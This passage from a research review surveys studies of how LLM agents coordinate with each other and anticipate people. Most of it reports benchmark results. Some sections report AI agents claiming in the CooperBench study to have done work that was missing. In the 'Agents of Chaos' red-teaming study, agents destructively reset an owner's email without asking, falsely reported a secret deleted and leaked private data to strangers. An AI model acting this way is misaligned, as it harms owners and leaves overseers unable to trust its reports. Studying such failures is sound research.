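Part of the reason is how they merged the code. Git, the standard program for combining versions of a project, reports a conflict when both patches change the same block of lines. With an ordinary Git merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without, and Claude pairs passed 16.7% with messages and 12.3% without. If that merge didn't pass, the evaluation program tried keeping both agents' lines, then had a small language model fix what was left. After these repairs, GPT-5 pairs passed 27.9% with or without messages, and Claude pairs passed 25.9% with messages and 27.3% without.

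Messages helped the two strongest models avoid conflicts, but mostly ones that the evaluation program could repair anyway. In a project without such repairs, the same messages would have improved results by several percentage points. No merging program could have fixed the remaining failures.

Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing spatial coordination (agreeing on who edits which lines) from semantic coordination (agreeing on what the code should do). The agents were fairly good at spatial coordination. When one of them sent a plan in the first turn, patches conflicted in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Pairs that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths, and asked fewer questions per plan sent.

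Two agents can edit the right lines and still produce incorrect code, as one task shows. In the template engine Jinja, the `groupby` filter groups items, such as users by city. Agent 1 had to add an option, `case_sensitive`, that controls whether "CA" and "ca" count as different cities. It had to be off by default, to match an existing filter. Agent 2 had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belong in the same parameter list, so the agents had to coordinate.

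The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about line numbers and who would edit first. To avoid a conflict, Agent 2 put both options into its own patch, then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default. Agent 1 had said earlier that the default should match the existing filter, but it didn't notice the discrepancy, and the task failed.

The instructions probably encouraged the agents to discuss little except line numbers. They told the agents to prevent merge conflicts, name exact line ranges and divide each file into separate sections. They didn't tell them to agree on default values or on how the two features should behave together. Khatua and colleagues think better wording would help only a little, because they had already revised the prompt several times in response to failures, with marginal gains. But those revisions were also mostly about avoiding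 conflicts.

### Expectation, commitment and communication

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause.

| Cause | Share | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent hears what its partner is doing and works as if the partner weren't doing it |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent doesn't do what it promised, or reports work that is missing |
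| Communication | 26% | Agents don't pass on what matters, or leave questions unanswered |

With 50 runs, the true share of expectation failures could be between about 29% and 56%, and the share of communication failures between 16% and 40%. The ranking of the three causes is therefore uncertain, though each is clearly common.

In the paper's example of an expectation failure, Agent A announces that it will edit `prompts.py` and call `get_global_filters()`, a function that Agent B is writing. B states where in the code it will insert `GLOBAL_FILTERS`. Each agent has now told the other what it needs to know. To use this information, A has to write code for a version of `prompts.py` that doesn't exist yet, its own copy with B's additions. But everything A can check contradicts the expectation that B's code will be there. If A opens the file, B's function is missing, and if A runs the code,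 the call fails. A then carries on as if B's code will not exist, and the merge fails.

A had correctly named the function B would write, so it would presumably have answered a question about B's plans correctly. But it failed to use this prediction some steps later, when the only code in its context was its own. Llama 2 had a similar gap between prediction and action in Rock, Paper, Scissors, although its partner's last move was always in the prompt.

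In another failed run, agent A renamed a method from `edit_file` to `edit_files` and changed it to accept several files. Agent B wrote that it would continue from its own copy of the code, which still had the old method. After the merge, B's code expected a single file name but received a list of files, and the program reported that no such file existed.

Commitment failures are harder for the partner to guard against. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as done, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report and couldn't test the claim because the two agents were working on separate copies of the code. In the example of a communication failure, an agent asked "Which approach would you prefer?" and never got an answer.

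Some cases fit several categories. In one, agent A warned agent B that they would get a conflict if B also added A's code for a data type called `guid` to its copy. B answered that it would add the complete section, including A's type. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes this as B ignoring the warning. B may instead have been trying to avoid the conflict, since Git can merge two identical additions without a conflict. But B's version left out the curly braces that A had specified. The merged code kept B's version, and the tests failed.

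Khatua and colleagues suggest that expectation failures come partly from training, though they didn't test this. Developers train models to distrust claims they can't verify, which is sensible when a user may be trying to mislead them. But an agent whose partner works in a separate workspace has to accept such claims and build on code it can't see.

Agents can often adjust when they get an accurate description of a partner's finished change. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) studied patches that work separately but break each other without a textual conflict. On tasks built around 12 helper functions from the web framework Django, 97% of the patches interfered when agents had no information about each other's changes. When an agent received an accurate message about its partner's completed change, 82% of these failures disappeared. The researchers designed the tasks to cause interference,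 so the 97% doesn't measure how common such failures are. The 82% suggests that many agents fail because their partners send plans and unreliable reports instead of correct descriptions of finished code.

Better messages may not be enough, though. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (November 2026) reported on pairs of agents that had to agree on a shared interface or reconcile incompatible edits. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 often discussed the right topics but still failed because of how they communicated and how they acted on what they had heard.

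### Telling the right partner and nobody else

The agents in CooperBench could safely tell each other everything, but in an office, some facts should reach one colleague and not another. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with 160 workplace scenarios for three to five agents, who can post to everyone or write to chosen recipients.

In one scenario, a manager, a personnel officer and a finance officer plan layoffs. Each agent starts with facts it may share publicly, facts it may share only in private, and secrets. It also has a list of which role knows about which subject, and a goal. The manager's goal, for example, is to find the earliest lawful date for the layoffs. In a published example, the manager sends a policy question to finance instead of personnel, and the personnel officer uses the public channel to name an employee who is on protected leave.

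Another language model, GPT-5.2, judges each conversation on four measures:

- disclosure: whether agents gave the permitted facts to the right people through the right channel;
- inquiry: whether they asked the right expert for what they lacked;
- efficiency: how early they received the facts they needed;
- privacy violations: how often restricted facts reached someone who shouldn't have them.

The overall score is a geometric mean, so a very low result on one measure pulls the whole score towards zero.

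YS and colleagues compared a plain prompt with several aids. One, ToM-Coach, makes an extra call to the same language model before every turn. The coach reads the conversation as the agent has seen it and writes a short note on what the others want, what they think of the agent, and where a secret might slip out. The agent reads this note before acting. The coach keeps no memory between turns. A second aid, ToM-Belief, keeps a running record of what each participant knows.

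| Model | Score, plain | Score, coach | Score, running record | Violations, plain | Violations, coach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 53% | 62% | 61% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38% | 48% | 56% | 24.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 40% | 48% | 51% | 10.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 32% | 40% | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 29% | 30% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20% | 30% | 33% | 3.5% | 3.1% |

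Coaching raised the score and reduced violations for all six models. The share of conversations containing a violation fell from 30.9% to 12.8%. Disclosure also improved, so the agents didn't protect secrets simply by saying less. The paper's abstract attributes GPT-4o's rise to 40% to coaching, but the detailed results give that figure for the running record.

It is less clear that thinking about other minds caused the improvement. The coach gives the model an extra chance to think before every turn, so a note on some other subject might also have helped. For GPT-5, a prompt with a privacy checklist and no analysis of the other agents reduced violations to 3.8%, a lower rate than with coaching.

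Inquiry was the weakest measure for nearly every model, at 13–32%, and YS and colleagues call it the bottleneck. That conclusion is doubtful for GPT-5. With coaching, it scored only 29% on inquiry but 99% on efficiency, so its agents usually received what they needed very early. Inquiry counts only deliberate questions, not facts that colleagues volunteer, so GPT-5's agents may have asked little because their colleagues had already told them. This explanation doesn't fit the weaker models. GPT-4o, for example, scored 15% on inquiry and 16% on efficiency with the plain prompt, so its agents neither asked for the facts nor received them in good time.

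Conversations lasted about 18 rounds on average, but in all conditions agents exchanged most of the useful information in the first four and mostly repeated themselves after that. Sharing information mainly at the start is enough when nobody's facts change during the conversation, as in these scenarios. It would work badly in a codebase, where an agent has something new to report after every edit.

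### Pooling what each agent knows

Agents that can share all their information still have to combine it correctly. Wang, Yang and colleagues examined this in *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (July 2026), using 180 tasks in which agents discuss a decision and all receive the same reward. In two-thirds of the tasks, two agents design a menu, each knowing about some of the ingredients and some of the guests' tastes. In the rest, three agents divide jobs among themselves. Each knows its own limits on time and other resources but sees only part of the shared budget, so one agent might see 80 when the team has 200.

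A standard optimisation program can find the best decision given the full information, so the researchers could score each decision as a percentage of the maximum, with zero for any decision that breaks a limit. They compared three conditions for the job tasks.

| Model | Divided information, discussion | Full information, one agent, no discussion | Full information, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
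| GPT-5.1 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 95.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5 | 79.8 | 87.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.7 | 40.5 | 55.0 |

The difference between the first and last columns is the loss from dividing the information, which ranges from 5 points for GPT-4.1-mini to 34 for DeepSeek. The difference between the last two columns is the gain from discussion, which ranges from 4 points for GPT-5.1 to 21 for GLM-4.7. For GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, the gain was large enough that a group with divided information did better than a single agent that had all the information.

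In one case from the paper, a single agent with full information worked out that a set of kitchen jobs would take one worker 7 units of time when only 6 were available, but assigned the jobs to that worker anyway. In the group version, the worker rejected a proposal that exceeded its limits. This suggests that partners who each check a plan against what they know can catch mistakes its author overlooked.

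Some of this benefit may come from having several attempts, since the groups had up to six rounds and the single agent had only one. Wang and colleagues also switched off the models' internal reasoning. With it on, the single agent might have caught its own mistake. A single agent with several rounds to revise its plan would be a fairer comparison.

In the menu tasks, GPT-5.1 agents had trouble mainly when they had to interpret descriptions. When they knew the guests' tastes as numbers, they scored 95.6, nearly as much as one fully informed agent. When they had partial written descriptions of the guests, they scored 56.0, compared with 90.7 for the fully informed agent, and 40% of their discussions ended without a valid menu. Some smaller models failed even with the numbers. GPT-4.1-mini scored 12.1 on those tasks, compared with 94.6 when one agent had all the information.

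The ingredients and budgets in these tasks stay fixed while the agents talk, so an agent that has understood its partners' facts can rely on them until the end. Even the good scores therefore show only that models can align their beliefs once, whereas the agents in CooperBench had to realign theirs after every change.

### When agents can see each other's code

CooperBench is open to criticism for keeping agents in separate workspaces. Human programmers rarely rely for long on colleagues' descriptions of their work, because they can look at the code. If agents fail only when they can't see each other's code, the benchmark has measured the effect of that restriction. Human pairs did well under the same constraints, which partly answers the criticism but doesn't show how well agents do in ordinary conditions.

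Later tests let agents see each other's work. *docs* (ProKil, 2026), a report in the benchmark's code repository, compared several arrangements of agents using the newer GPT-5.5 on 50 tasks in May 2026. A later report from the same project (CooperBench, 2026) covered all the tasks. In one arrangement, a lead agent also divides the work and combines the results, and both agents share a task list and a folder.

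| Arrangement with GPT-5.5 | 50 tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, messages only | 26% | not tested |
| One agent | 48% | 56% |
| Two agents, messages and shared Git | 56% | 51% |
| Lead and member, task list, shared folder | 62% | 61% |
| The same without formal requests and replies | 70% | 62% |

When two agents could only exchange messages, they still succeeded about half as often as one agent, although GPT-5.5 is a better coder than GPT-5. Most of the gap disappeared with shared Git, which lets each agent fetch its partner's code. So the critics are largely right about the size of the original effect. The messages-only result also reflects stricter scoring, because the evaluation program now usually tested only one agent's patch when there was a conflict.

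Even with access to the code, two equal agents did no better than one. On the full set they scored 5 points lower, and with a second agent program, CooperBench (2026) found that two agents scored 42% and one scored 56%. The agents could write both features but often didn't combine them into working code. When pairs with shared Git failed, the tests couldn't start in 72% of cases, usually because the combined code was broken.

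The project's report also records that both agents submitted identical patches in 32% of pairs. It treats this as a failure in which they copied one feature and lost the other, but identical patches can contain both features. In a run that ProKil describes, the agents had merged each other's work so thoroughly that they submitted the same 243 lines, with both features working. The evaluation program at first failed them because it couldn't apply the same patch twice.

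The team with a lead scored about 5 points higher than a single agent on the full set, but it took longer, with a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds. This was because the lead typically kept working for more than two minutes after its partner had finished. On tasks of this size, adding a second agent therefore improves reliability slightly but doesn't save time.

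Other systems have done better without a permanent lead. *Relic* (2026) reports 79.1% for two equal agents on 469 of the tasks, after excluding those it classes as broken, compared with 59.1% for the project's own pairs with shared Git and 74.4% for its best team with a lead. In a smaller check that used Claude Opus 4.6 for every arrangement, Relic's pairs solved 28 of 47 tasks, a single agent solved 26, and ordinary pairs solved 13. The pairs' advantage over a single agent could easily be chance, but their advantage over ordinary pairs is too large for that, so the poor results of early 2026 aren't a fixed limit on what two agents can do.

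### Structure in place of foresight

Much of this improvement came from changing how the work was arranged, without making the agents any better at anticipating each other, since an agent that can read its partner's patch has little need to predict it. In ProKil's tests, the team lost 16 of its 31 successes without the shared folder, 11 without the task list, and none without the formal protocol for requests and replies.

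Working in sequence goes further, since the second agent starts from the first agent's finished code. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 on 28 pairs of tasks. A sequential team never broke a feature that a single agent had got right, while a parallel team did so in 7 cases. The most common remaining failure was the second agent damaging the first agent's feature while adding its own. So the researchers had the first agent hand over a small test with its code and required the second agent to keep that test passing. Successes rose from 5 to 8 on 14 closely connected tasks.

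These samples are tiny, and the researchers designed the remedy after studying failures on the same 14 tasks. On 14 others, where this type of failure didn't occur, the number of successes fell from 9 to 8. Still, the mechanism is simple: a failing test shows the second agent when it has broken something, so it doesn't have to remember what its partner intended.

Having a planner divide the work in advance shifts the need for prediction from the agents to the planner. When CooperAgents had a planner split closely connected tasks into separate regions of code, 12 of 14 merges still conflicted. To divide the work cleanly, the planner would have to know which lines each agent was going to change, and nobody knows that until the code exists.

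Commercial coding tools that use several sub-agents run into the same difficulty. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a job in Kimi Code where one sub-agent wrote a library and another wrote its tests, without a complete agreement on how the two should fit together. The first joint run produced nine failures. In another job, a sub-agent replaced files in a shared folder with a different layout. The main agent noticed and repaired the damage in both cases, but the sub-agents had already done some of the work wrongly.

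Simple bookkeeping can keep agents from repeating each other's work. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, gave coding agents a shared log in which they claimed tasks before starting them. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes a more detailed version in which agents declare the changes they intend to make and a program checks whether these changes can coexist. The paper appeared before its main evaluation was done. Agents can see from a log of claims who is working on what, but Agent 2 in the Jinja task couldn't have learned from one which default value its partner needed.

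The most recent comparison, *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, tested seven combinations of model and agent program. In all seven, a single agent given both sets of requirements succeeded more often than two agents working in parallel. Letting the agents know about each other and exchange messages helped only marginally, and repairing the combined code afterwards recovered little of the loss. Having the agents work in sequence, or agree on who owned which part, recovered much of it. The paper describes both remedies as impractical for large projects, where many programmers send out agents without a common plan. Working in sequence also gives up the speed that was the reason for using several agents.

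How much foresight agents need in practice depends on how often their work conflicts. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 79.4% of 33,596 proposed changes by coding agents in popular projects were open at the same time as another agent's. When the researchers merged 601 pairs of overlapping proposals by the same type of agent, 19.8% conflicted. They didn't choose the pairs to be representative, but the rate is far below the 77.3% that Khatua and colleagues built into CooperBench. Most parallel work by agents probably needs less coordination than CooperBench's tasks do.

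The Jinja agents' patches could merge without a text conflict and still be wrong, so a count of conflicts would miss these failures. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* searched real projects for pairs of changes that merge cleanly but break each other, and found few in the reviewed history. Reviewers may have caught such pairs before they were merged, or the pairs may be rare to begin with. To tell which, researchers would have to observe agents' work before anyone reviews it.

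## Anticipating human users and teammates

An agent can sometimes predict what a copy of itself will do by asking what it would do in the same situation, but this works less well with people because its own habits are a poor guide to theirs. Suppose Ana asks the robot, "Can you get the cup?" She hasn't said which cup she means or that a friend is about to arrive, and she may always drink from the blue one out of habit. No record of the flat contains any of this, so the robot has to infer it from what she says and does.

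### Expecting people to be too rational

Language models often predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, tested this with records of people choosing between gambles. A typical choice might be between $5 for certain and a 50% chance of $12. The gamble is worth $6 on average (0.5 × $12), so a player who maximises expected value takes it, but many people prefer the certain $5.

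The researchers used 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They asked models to reason step by step and predict what a participant would choose. They then correlated the predictions with the choices that maximise expected value and with the choices people made.

| Predictions by | Correlation with expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
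| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o predicted that people would choose almost as a perfectly rational gambler would, but their actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

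Step-by-step reasoning still helped GPT-4o overall. Without it, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with people's choices and 0.28 with expected value. Reasoning made the predictions less noisy, but the remaining errors were mostly predictions that people would choose more rationally than they did.

People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second experiment, models and people inferred what someone wanted from that person's choices, and GPT-4o's inferences correlated with people's at 0.97. A user may therefore find a model's explanation of someone's behaviour convincing even when the model would have predicted that behaviour badly.

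These models date from 2024, but a later study had similar results. *Strategizing with AI* (2025) used a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two-thirds, a player who expects an average of 50 picks 33. A player who expects everyone else to pick 33 picks 22, and perfectly rational players would all pick 0. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* lists five models in the test, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models often lost because they expected people to reason through more steps than people did, which HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes as playing "too smart".

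Newer models may be a better guide to what people like than to how they judge evidence. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested models on experiments that psychologists and economists had designed to reveal human biases. Larger and more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, but frequently gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. If such a model predicts a user's behavior from what it would do itself, it may come close on her tastes but overestimate how carefully she weighs evidence. However, the study measured the models' own choices, not their predictions of people.

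### Fifty people and a map

Teammates respond to each other for half an hour or more, whereas each gamble is an isolated choice. *Humans' ALMANAC*, published in June 2026, recorded 25 pairs of people working on the Map Task, a classic exercise. The guide has a map with landmarks and a route. The follower has a similar map with one landmark in the wrong place and no route. The follower has to draw the route from the guide's instructions, and can erase, undo the last edit or clear the drawing. The two communicate by typing. In 13 of the 25 sessions, the guide could see the drawing in progress.

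The researchers also wanted to know what the participants were thinking. They paused each session three times for a short spoken report. Afterwards, each person went back through their own actions with screenshots, explained every one, and picked labels for three things:

- what the team was doing, such as working towards a shared understanding;
- whether the partner seemed to understand the situation;
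- what the person's own action was for, such as carrying out an agreed plan or repairing a mistake.

This produced 2,987 annotated actions. People may have invented some of these reasons after the fact, so the researchers compared the explanations with spoken reports, using a text-similarity score on which identical texts get 1. The spoken reports scored 0.43 against the same person's later explanations and 0.33 against other people's explanations from the same stage, so the annotations reflect something specific to each person.

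Six models then predicted what each participant would do next. Four worked from a prompt containing the history so far and a short profile of the person. The other two were small Qwen3 models that the researchers had trained on 19 of the sessions. The test used the remaining six sessions.

A guide can only send messages, so all six models predicted its type of action perfectly. Predicting the follower's actions is the real test, and the table shows how often each model predicted the right type, first from the history alone and then with the person's own annotations from before that action.

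| Model | Guide watching: history | Guide watching: with annotations | Guide not watching: history | Guide not watching: with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 58% | 59% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 51% | 54% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46% | 48% | 54% | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 56% | – | 54% | – |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 52% | – | 52% | – |

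The researchers don't report how accurate a model would be if it always predicted the follower's most frequent action, but their counts allow an estimate. In the test sessions where the guide wasn't watching, the two players together sent 67 messages per session, and the follower took about 52 other actions. If followers sent half the messages, always predicting "message" would be right 39% of the time. If they sent all of them, it would be right 56% of the time, which is still below GPT-5.5's 59%.

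When the guide was watching, the same assumption gives 45%, about what Llama and Qwen3.6 scored from the history alone. GPT-5.5 therefore probably beats the rule by 10 to 20 points, while some of the others hardly beat it. Predicting that the follower will repeat their last type of action might be a harder rule to beat, because people often draw or erase several times in a row.

The true annotations helped GPT-5.5 by only 2 points. It gained about as much by first writing down its own guess about the person's state of mind, which brought it to 58% and 60%. One reason may be that the annotations give little information about the type of action. For example, a follower carrying out an agreed plan may equally well draw a line or type "ok".

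The models could predict that a guide would write a message, but they predicted its content poorly. When the researchers compared the guides' messages with predictions made from the history alone, the similarity scores were between 0.20 and 0.33.

The models also predicted the labels participants had chosen. For followers, the four prompted models got the partner's understanding right 67–76% of the time and the person's own reasons 52–60% of the time. For guides, the figures were 34–58% and 23–32%. The paper concludes that models infer the shared side of a collaboration better than they infer private reasoning.

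That conclusion depends on how often each label occurs. In the test sessions, participants said their partner understood and was on the same page for 65% of actions. The most common reason for their own actions covered only 42%. A model that always picked the most common label would therefore also score much higher on the partner's understanding than on participants' own reasons. Relative to that baseline, the models' scores on followers' own reasons are, if anything, more impressive. These percentages combine guides and followers, so we would need separate counts to settle the point.

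Guides' thinking was harder for the models to infer than followers' thinking. A follower mostly reacts to instructions the models can read, while a guide plans the route and tracks the follower's progress but may not write any of it down.

### Filling in an unclear instruction

When people ask for help, they often leave out what they expect a partner to work out. *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) tests agents on such requests in a grid world with locked doors, coloured keys and gems. A simulated person walks part of the way towards a gem and then asks an agent for help. In one scenario, the person stops next to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem they seem to want is behind both that door and a yellow one, so a helpful agent brings both keys.

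Twelve of the 20 scenarios have unclear instructions. Six leave out necessary information, and the other six have more than one possible meaning. The agent, called Tomcat, ran on three models with two prompts. The basic prompt explained the task and walked through two examples. The richer prompt had extra rules, including one to infer which gem the person wants, and seven examples of correct reasoning. For comparison, 52 students took the agent's role with essentially the same information as in the basic prompt.

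| | Identified the person's goal | Planned the steps correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 50% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, richer prompt | 85% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, basic prompt | 60% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, richer prompt | 80% | 70% |
| Gemma 3 27B, basic prompt | 5% | 5% |
| Gemma 3 27B, richer prompt | 30% | 30% |
| Students | 80% | 71% |

Saad and colleagues conclude that the two stronger models perform about as well as people, but the models do so only with the richer prompt, which contains five more examples than the students saw. With the same information as the students, the best model scored 20 points lower than they did. With the richer prompt, GPT-4o led the students by 5 points, the value of a single scenario.

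The students didn't find the task easy either. In one scenario, the person asks for "the red key" when there are two, one of them locked behind a blue door. The person is already walking towards the blue key, so the agent should bring the red key that is within reach. Only 56% of the students worked out what the person wanted. In such cases, the right answer is whatever the designers meant. The person could also say which key they meant, and an agent that asked would have less to infer.

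### When the user is wrong about the situation

Sometimes an instruction is clear but rests on a mistake. *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a home cook who wants to make Chinese hot pot and stirs sesame paste into boiling water, expecting it to dissolve like a stock cube. When it doesn't, the cook tries more heat and more stirring. The small model InternLM3-8B suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch, which doesn't correct the cook's mistake, whereas GPT-5 explained that the paste is a dipping sauce.

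Ruan and colleagues define the problem in terms of the true state *s*\*, the user's goal *g* and the user's belief *b*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. There is a divergence when *b* gives the true state a probability far below 1. The user then chooses actions that would make sense if the belief were right, so an agent can reason backwards from those actions τ and from what the user has observed, *o*:

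*P*(*b* | *o*, *g*, τ) ∝ *P*(τ | *o*, *g*, *b*) × *P*(*b* | *o*, *g*).

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent thinks the cook is equally likely to have mistaken the paste for stock or to know it is a sauce and be experimenting. A mistaken cook would turn up the heat with probability 0.8, and an experimenting cook with probability 0.1. If the agent sees the cook turn up the heat, the probability that the cook is mistaken rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

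The benchmark, SynchToM, measures how close models come to the ideal that the formula describes. Its 390 cases cover software problems, personal preferences, teaching and cultural differences. A language model wrote each user's mistaken belief and a record of ten steps in which the user acts on it. Another model, Qwen3-32B, scored the answers on whether they explained the user's belief, described the user's background and solved the problem. The table gives averages over the four areas for six of the models, first without the record of steps and then with all of it.

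| Model | Belief, no steps | Belief, ten steps | Solution, no steps | Solution, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60 | 69 | 47 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58 | 66 | 48 | 69 |
| Kimi K2 | 55 | 65 | 47 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 53 | 36 | 63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39 | 50 | 27 | 52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26 | 33 | 12 | 31 |

Seeing what the user had tried helped every model, but it improved the solutions much more than the explanations of the user's belief. A failed attempt rules out one solution, so a model can make progress on the problem without understanding the mistake behind the attempt. The scores are also rough. When Ruan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 score the same answers, it gave the same mark for the solution only half the time, though it was within one point in 88% of cases.

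Three of the models produced better solutions when told the user's true belief and background, and worse ones when given another user's. This shows that models use such information when they have it, as they did in *SimpleToM* when reminded of what Mary knew. The result is weaker evidence that the models' own inferences about users drive their solutions, because almost any misleading text might make solutions worse.

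Ruan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 6,522 similar cases using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The solution counted for 40% of the reward, the user's belief and background for 25% each, and correct formatting for 10%. With ten steps visible, the average solution score rose from 52 to 56 and the average belief score from 50 to 53. Solution scores rose most, by 6 points, in cultural differences, which the training data didn't cover.

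The scores for the user's background fell in 10 of 12 comparisons, although the training rewarded them. When the model couldn't see any steps, its score for solutions in the cultural cases also fell from 24 to 14. So the training made the model somewhat better at solving users' problems without making it better at understanding users in general. Training another copy on solutions alone would show whether the reward for beliefs helped.

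The agent in SynchToM only gives advice. In customer service, the user often has to carry out the agent's advice on a device the agent can't control. Tau2-bench, a 2025 benchmark by Victor Barres and colleagues, simulates this situation with a language model playing the customer. In its telecom tasks, the agent can change the customer's account, but only the customer can change settings on the phone, such as airplane mode. Agents solved considerably fewer tasks when they had to guide the customer than when they controlled both the account and the phone. When guiding the customer, the agent has to keep track of what the customer has already done, what the phone now shows, and whether the customer, who isn't a technician, understood the last instruction.

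### Cooking with people

A simulated customer may be easier to read than a real one, and an earlier experiment with human players suggests how much the difference can matter. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers in a version of Overcooked with an agent running GPT-4o mini. Because the game keeps running while the language model generates an answer, simple rules handled most of the agent's moves, and the model occasionally adjusted them. One version of the agent also had a theory-of-mind module, which analyzed the game so far and wrote a note of up to 100 words on the player's habits, such as a preference for preparing ingredients over serving.

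The researchers first tried both versions with a scripted partner. The agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. Each average comes from only ten games with widely varying scores, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, though Zhang and colleagues call the result conclusive.

With people, the module made no significant difference. The players' best scores averaged between 164 and 177 without it and between 165 and 181 with it, depending on who could send messages. A note about a scripted partner stays accurate because the partner's habits are fixed, but people get better at the game and adapt to the agent, so a note about how they played a minute ago may be out of date. People may also make up for an agent that misreads them.

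Players still felt that the agent with the module understood them better, and they found it easier to understand. Feeling understood by an agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent makes the team more effective. Teams scored lowest when both sides could send messages, and most participants thought messaging made the game more of a burden.

### Two weeks with owners and strangers

In all these experiments, the agent has one partner with the same goal. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and control of a computer, and connected them to shared chat servers. Each agent had an owner, but anyone could write to it. Over two weeks, 20 researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. Two of the agents, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The other four, including Ash and Jarvis, ran on Kimi K2.5.

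Ash misjudged what its owner would want. A researcher who wasn't its owner told it a made-up password in confidence, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup, and did so once the researcher agreed. Its owner, who had spent a long time getting the account to work, wrote, "You broke my toy." Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash hadn't checked with its owner before the reset, and Shapira and colleagues point out that coding agents also rarely ask for clarification when instructions are vague.

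In the same episode, Ash misjudged who could see what. It announced in a public channel that it would "reply silently via email only", so everyone there learned that a secret existed.

Jarvis misjudged what a stranger was entitled to know. The researchers had planted a Social Security number, bank details and medical information in its owner's email. Jarvis refused when a stranger asked for the number, but sent the whole email, unredacted, when the stranger asked for that instead. It recognised the number as private when the request named it, but didn't consider what the stranger would learn from reading the email. In a similar case, Ash gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine of them.

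Ash also misjudged what would satisfy an angry person. It had published the names of six researchers without asking, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected each offer and demanded more, until Ash had deleted all the names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. A reasonable partner would eventually have suspected that no concession would be enough. Ash had again overlooked its owner's wishes. When the owner stepped in and said that the server was Ash's own, Ash immediately agreed to stay.

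A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's chat account. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the person using the chat account, who said they were the owner. The agents did not consider that an impostor would have given the same answer.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures happen, so their cases can't be used to estimate how common the failures are. The researchers were also trying to cause trouble, which most users aren't. Some of the failures have simpler explanations than a poor understanding of people. The agents had no reliable way to verify who was writing to them, and nothing prevented them from running a stranger's commands. A permission system could have stopped Jarvis from sending the email without helping it understand what strangers should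 know. It would have helped less with Ash, which was allowed to change its own email setup but needed to foresee that its owner would object.

Agents running the same model sometimes judged the same person differently. One researcher separately asked two such agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Mira moved it, but Doug refused. When the two later compared notes in a shared channel, Doug warned that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them, starting with friendly questions about research and then asking for access to files. Having two conversations to compare made this pattern much easier to see. Mira asked their owner for guidance and agreed to stop complying with such requests. No one had told either agent to look out for the other.

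## Giving agents an explicit model of their partners

Doug's warning about the researcher's approach gave Mira a simple partner model. Developers can also build partner models into an agent. The simplest way is to have the agent write down what it thinks its partners believe and intend. More elaborate methods test those ideas against what the partners do, or calculate which goals would explain their actions.

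### Belief notes in the prompt

A belief note is a short text that a language model writes after reading the history so far. The model then reads the note together with the history when it chooses an action.

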